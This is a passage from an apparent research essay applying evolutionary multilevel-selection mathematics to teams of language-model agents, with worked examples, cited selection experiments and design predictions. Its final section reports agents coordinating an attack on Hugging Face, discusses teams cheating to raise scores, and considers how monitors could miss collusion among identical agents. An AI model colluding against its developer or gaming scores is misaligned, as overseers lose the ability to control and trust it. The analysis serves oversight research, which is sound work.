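The derivation multiplies two probabilities. The cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group, and that group's descendants must then replace all the others. When selection is weak, a newcomer with a small advantage $s$ takes over a population of size $k$ with probability of about

$$\frac{1}{k}\left[1 + \frac{(k-1)\,s}{2}\right].$$

Inside its group, a cooperator has a disadvantage of $c + b/(n-1)$, because it pays the cost and is the only member that doesn't receive a share of its own gift. A group of cooperators has an advantage of $b - c$ over a group of defectors. The new cooperator therefore does better than a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage if

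$$(m-1)(b-c) > (n-1)\,c + b .$$

Rearranging gives $b/c > 1 + n/(m-2)$. When there are many groups, this is close to the simpler condition. With 20 teams of ten agents, the benefit must exceed 1.6 times the cost. With four teams of ten, it must exceed six times the cost, and with two, no benefit is large enough. With 20 teams of 100 agents, the benefit must exceed 6.6 times the cost.

These figures assume weak selection, no migration, and splits so rare that every group becomes uniform before the next split. With migration, the right side of the condition increases by the probability that an offspring migrates divided by the probability that a full group splits. If migration is ten times as likely as splitting, the benefit must be more than 11 times the cost even with very many groups. For agents, migration happens when a team loads a prompt or memory entry from another team. A public library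 of memory entries could therefore weaken selection among teams considerably, though it also spreads useful knowledge.

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a process distinct from kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived the same condition from kin selection theory. They note that relatedness equals one when groups compete in this model, because each group has become uniform by then. They also identify why cooperation spreads here, which is that the model assumes competition is strictly between groups. If related individuals also compete with each other for local places, this can cancel some or all of the benefit, as fixed rosters did for the sharers.

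The same problem can arise at the group level. *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes that in existing models of group selection, every group competes equally with every other. That assumption fails when a developer compares checkpoints only with others from the same training run, so the winner mostly displaces close relatives that have the same good traits.

Larger groups aren't always worse for cooperation. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, where individuals can respond to how others treated them, cooperation tended to do well when there were many groups of substantial size and the benefit of cooperation was large. Agents that remember which teammates shared may similarly help sustain sharing in a large team.

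### When the levels conflict

Traulsen and Nowak's groups split rarely, but outer loops can run at any speed. *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* includes the frequency of each level directly. At each step of its model, chance decides whether individuals replace others in their own group or whole groups replace other groups. Without mutation, the expected change in a trait is

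$$E(\Delta\bar z) = \sum_l p_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, \Omega_l),$$

where $p_l$ is the probability that level $l$ reproduces and $\Omega_l$ is the number of copies that each individual can then expect. The Price equation becomes a weighted average over levels.

For the original sharers and hoarders, a step of reproduction within systems of fixed size lowers the fraction of sharers by 0.049. A step in which whole systems reproduce in proportion to their mean fitness raises it by 0.077. Selection within systems therefore prevails, and the expected change is negative, when whole systems reproduce in fewer than 39% of steps.

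The levels need not conflict. In this model, an individual's fitness depends only on its own type. A group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitnesses plus $\kappa$ times a bonus for similarity among them. When $\kappa$ is zero, expected average fitness never falls at any level. This result would apply to a team whose score is the sum of its agents' scores, if no agent affects another's score. It doesn't apply to the sharers and hoarders, and it probably applies to few jobs that need a team.

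When $\kappa$ is large enough, every level below the highest one that reproduces has some population states in which its average fitness is expected to fall. The proof uses a population in which most groups consist entirely of a weaker type, while one group also contains a better type. The uniform groups receive the full bonus and displace the mixed group, so selection in the outer loop makes the better type rarer. A developer who selects teams for a consistent coding style could lose a better programmer this way.

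Whether conflict occurs at the highest level depends on details such as group size. With two types in groups of two, the expected change in average group fitness is never negative. A computer search found states where it is negative for groups of five and for every larger group size tested.

### The effect of timing

The two original systems of ten configurations, one with eight sharers and the other with two, can also show what happens if the inner loop runs more often than the outer one. Suppose agents first go through an extra inner round, in which configurations compete for the ten places in their own system, as with the fixed rosters. They then go through the developer's original outer round, in which the better system also grows faster.

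| Extra inner rounds | Share of sharers before the outer round | Share of sharers after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.413 |

With one extra inner round, sharing falls to 0.494 instead of rising to 0.531. The inner round lowers sharing by 0.049, and the outer round then raises it by only 0.043. The payoffs, team size and starting mix are the same in every row.

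Stricter selection in the outer round could offset the effect of more inner rounds. If the developer discarded system B and copied only system A, sharing would still be at 56% after five inner rounds and would fall to 49% after six. But all the systems would then be copies of system A, so the next outer round would have no differences between systems to select on.

In Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, one parameter combines speed and strictness:

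$$\lambda = \Lambda\,\frac{w_G}{w_I} .$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the rate at which groups reproduce relative to individuals, and $w_G$ and $w_I$ are the strengths of selection on groups and individuals. Running the inner loop twice as often therefore has the same effect on $\lambda$ as halving the strength of selection on groups.

Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give the value of $\lambda$ that cooperation needs to survive in the long run. It must exceed

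$$\lambda^* = \theta\,\frac{\pi_D(1) - \pi_C(1)}{G(1) - G(0)} .$$

The numerator is a defector's advantage over cooperators in a group where nearly everyone cooperates. The denominator is how much better the average member does in a group of cooperators than in a group of defectors. $\theta$ is larger when fewer groups start near full cooperation, and it is 1 when every starting mix is equally common.

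With the sharing payoffs, the advantage of hoarding is 0.5 and the advantage of an all-sharer team is 1.5, so $\lambda^*$ is one-third when $\theta$ is 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, two-thirds of agents end up as sharers. If the inner loop runs twice as fast, $\lambda$ falls to one-half and only one-third of agents end up as sharers; if it runs three times as fast, sharing disappears. The formulas assume very many large groups and no mutation, so the exact proportions wouldn't apply to a handful of teams.

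Some good mixtures can't survive under any outer loop of this kind. Suppose too many posts clutter the message board, so the best team has equal numbers of sharers and hoarders, and a team of only sharers does no better than one of only hoarders. The denominator is then zero, so no strength of selection among teams can preserve sharing. Cooney and colleagues call the general problem the "shadow of lower-level selection". If the best group is a mixture, the population never reaches the best average payoff, however strong competition among groups becomes. A developer can avoid this by assigning roles directly, so that sharers don't compete with hoarders for places.

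In Traulsen and Nowak's model, slow outer loops do no extra harm to cooperation if there is no migration. Small groups become uniform by chance, some with only cooperators, and stay that way until they split or disappear. Agent teams would rarely stay uniform for long, because agents keep rewriting prompts and loading outside text.

### Selection experiments with language models

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) combined games between language models with simulated selection. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool didn't reach 120, the players faced a known risk of losing everything they had kept. Unless that loss is certain, a player who contributes less than another in the same game earns more on average, whether or not the pool reaches 120.

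Huynh and colleagues had five commercial models play a six-player game, two models at a time, in every split of the six seats. They then simulated a population in which players tended to switch to models that earned more. When the population was a single group of six players, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners and usually contributed nothing in the last round. At a 90% risk of loss, the selected models would have met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

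With 30 players in random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always paid exactly its share. The winner changed when there were only seven or eight players. This fits the balance condition, because a single group has no variance between groups, so only success relative to teammates can matter. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won in both populations. The winners also changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models, so seven or eight isn't a general threshold.

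In this simulation, players imitated one another but whole groups never reproduced. Huynh and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026), in which prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but remained prosocial when it acted on groups.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, language models wrote strategies for three games after being told to be selfish or to serve the group. When simulated users copied the more successful assistants, the larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and poor results for everyone. In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Larger groups also differ less from one another. If groups form at random, the variance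 of their averages is only a sixteenth as large for groups of 64 as for groups of four, which leaves selection among groups less variation to act on.

### Predictions for design choices

In the table, "tested" means that experiments with learning agents or language models have compared the options, but only in simple games. "Partly tested" means that the experiments also changed something else or covered only part of the prediction. "Inferred" means that the prediction is based on mathematics or biology.

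| Design choice | Predicted effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Running all agents on the same weights | Ends selection within systems on traits that the weights alone determine, but not on prompts or memories | Partly tested |
| Resetting memory between jobs | Keeps selfish entries from accumulating | Inferred |
| Adding agents to each team | Favors selection within systems | Partly tested |
| Longer runs, with more copying before each outer round | Favors selection within systems | Inferred |
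| More competing systems | Favors selection between systems if they differ and exchange little | Partly tested |
| Rewarding and copying agents individually | Favors selection within systems | Tested |

Sharing weights makes the covariance zero by arithmetic, but its benefit for behavior is less certain because neither Wang and colleagues' experiment nor Avalon-M1 isolated the effect of sharing.

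If a developer erases all memory after each job, nothing is inherited, so useful entries are lost along with selfish ones. The developer could instead restore each team's memory from an older copy that has passed a check. This limits how many rounds of copying any entry goes through, much as a germ line does for the cells of a body.

Another option is to start each new store from a few randomly chosen entries. If many stores each start from $k$ entries, and all entries copy equally well at first, relatedness averages $1/k$, even if the stores later grow to hundreds of entries. With the strengths in the sharing example, selection among stores would initially prevail if each store started from three or fewer entries. However, a small sample omits most of what the old store contained.

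The number of founders also matters more than the number of agents. A team of 100 agents, half copied from one configuration and half from another, has the same relatedness as a team of two. A developer who needs a large team can therefore reduce conflict by filling it with copies of a few tested configurations, but the agents would then be more likely to make the same mistakes.

In long runs, selection within a team depends on the number of copying rounds, not the number of hours. A team that works for two days without copying any prompts or memory entries has gone through no such selection, while a team that saves and reloads entries every few minutes may have gone through hundreds of rounds. The simplest test would be to give two sets of identical teams the same work and the same outer rounds, but let one set reload its stored entries four times as often. If the prediction is right, entries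 that spread at the team's expense should become more common in that set than in the other.

Adding competing systems helps less if they are all variants of one product, and a noisy test lowers $s_b$ however many systems compete. Developers rarely have 20 independent teams to choose from, so they may find it easier to reduce $v_w$ or $s_w$. The clearest way to reduce $s_w$ is to stop copying agents according to their individual success. It is also the best-supported change, although nobody has tested it on a team that does long software jobs.

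### When identical agents act together

Weak selection within a team doesn't make the team safe, because agents can act together against their developer even if they are identical and none gains copies at another's expense. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some agents sacrificed their own success for the group.

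The within-system term would miss agents cooperating against the developer because it only compares agents with their teammates. If all of them take part, the trait doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. If only some take part, and they leave fewer copies because they gave up their own tasks, the covariance is negative. One would also expect a negative within-system term for helping the group in a good repair team whose agents spend time sharing verified results. The equation doesn't include what the developer wanted, so it can't distinguish cooperation on the assigned task from cooperation against the developer.

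The other two terms could reveal the problem, but only if the trait being measured is the harmful behavior. If cheating raises a team's score and the developer copies the teams with the highest scores, the between-system term for cheating is positive. If training makes all copies of a model more willing to cheat, the change appears in the transmission term. A developer who measures only how often agents share results would miss both effects.

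Some measures that reduce conflict inside a team may also make it easier for its agents to act together. Copies of one model tend to have the same dispositions, and under a shared reward none of them gains by exposing the others. It therefore makes sense for the agents that monitor a team to have different weights from the team's agents and a reward that doesn't depend on the team's score.
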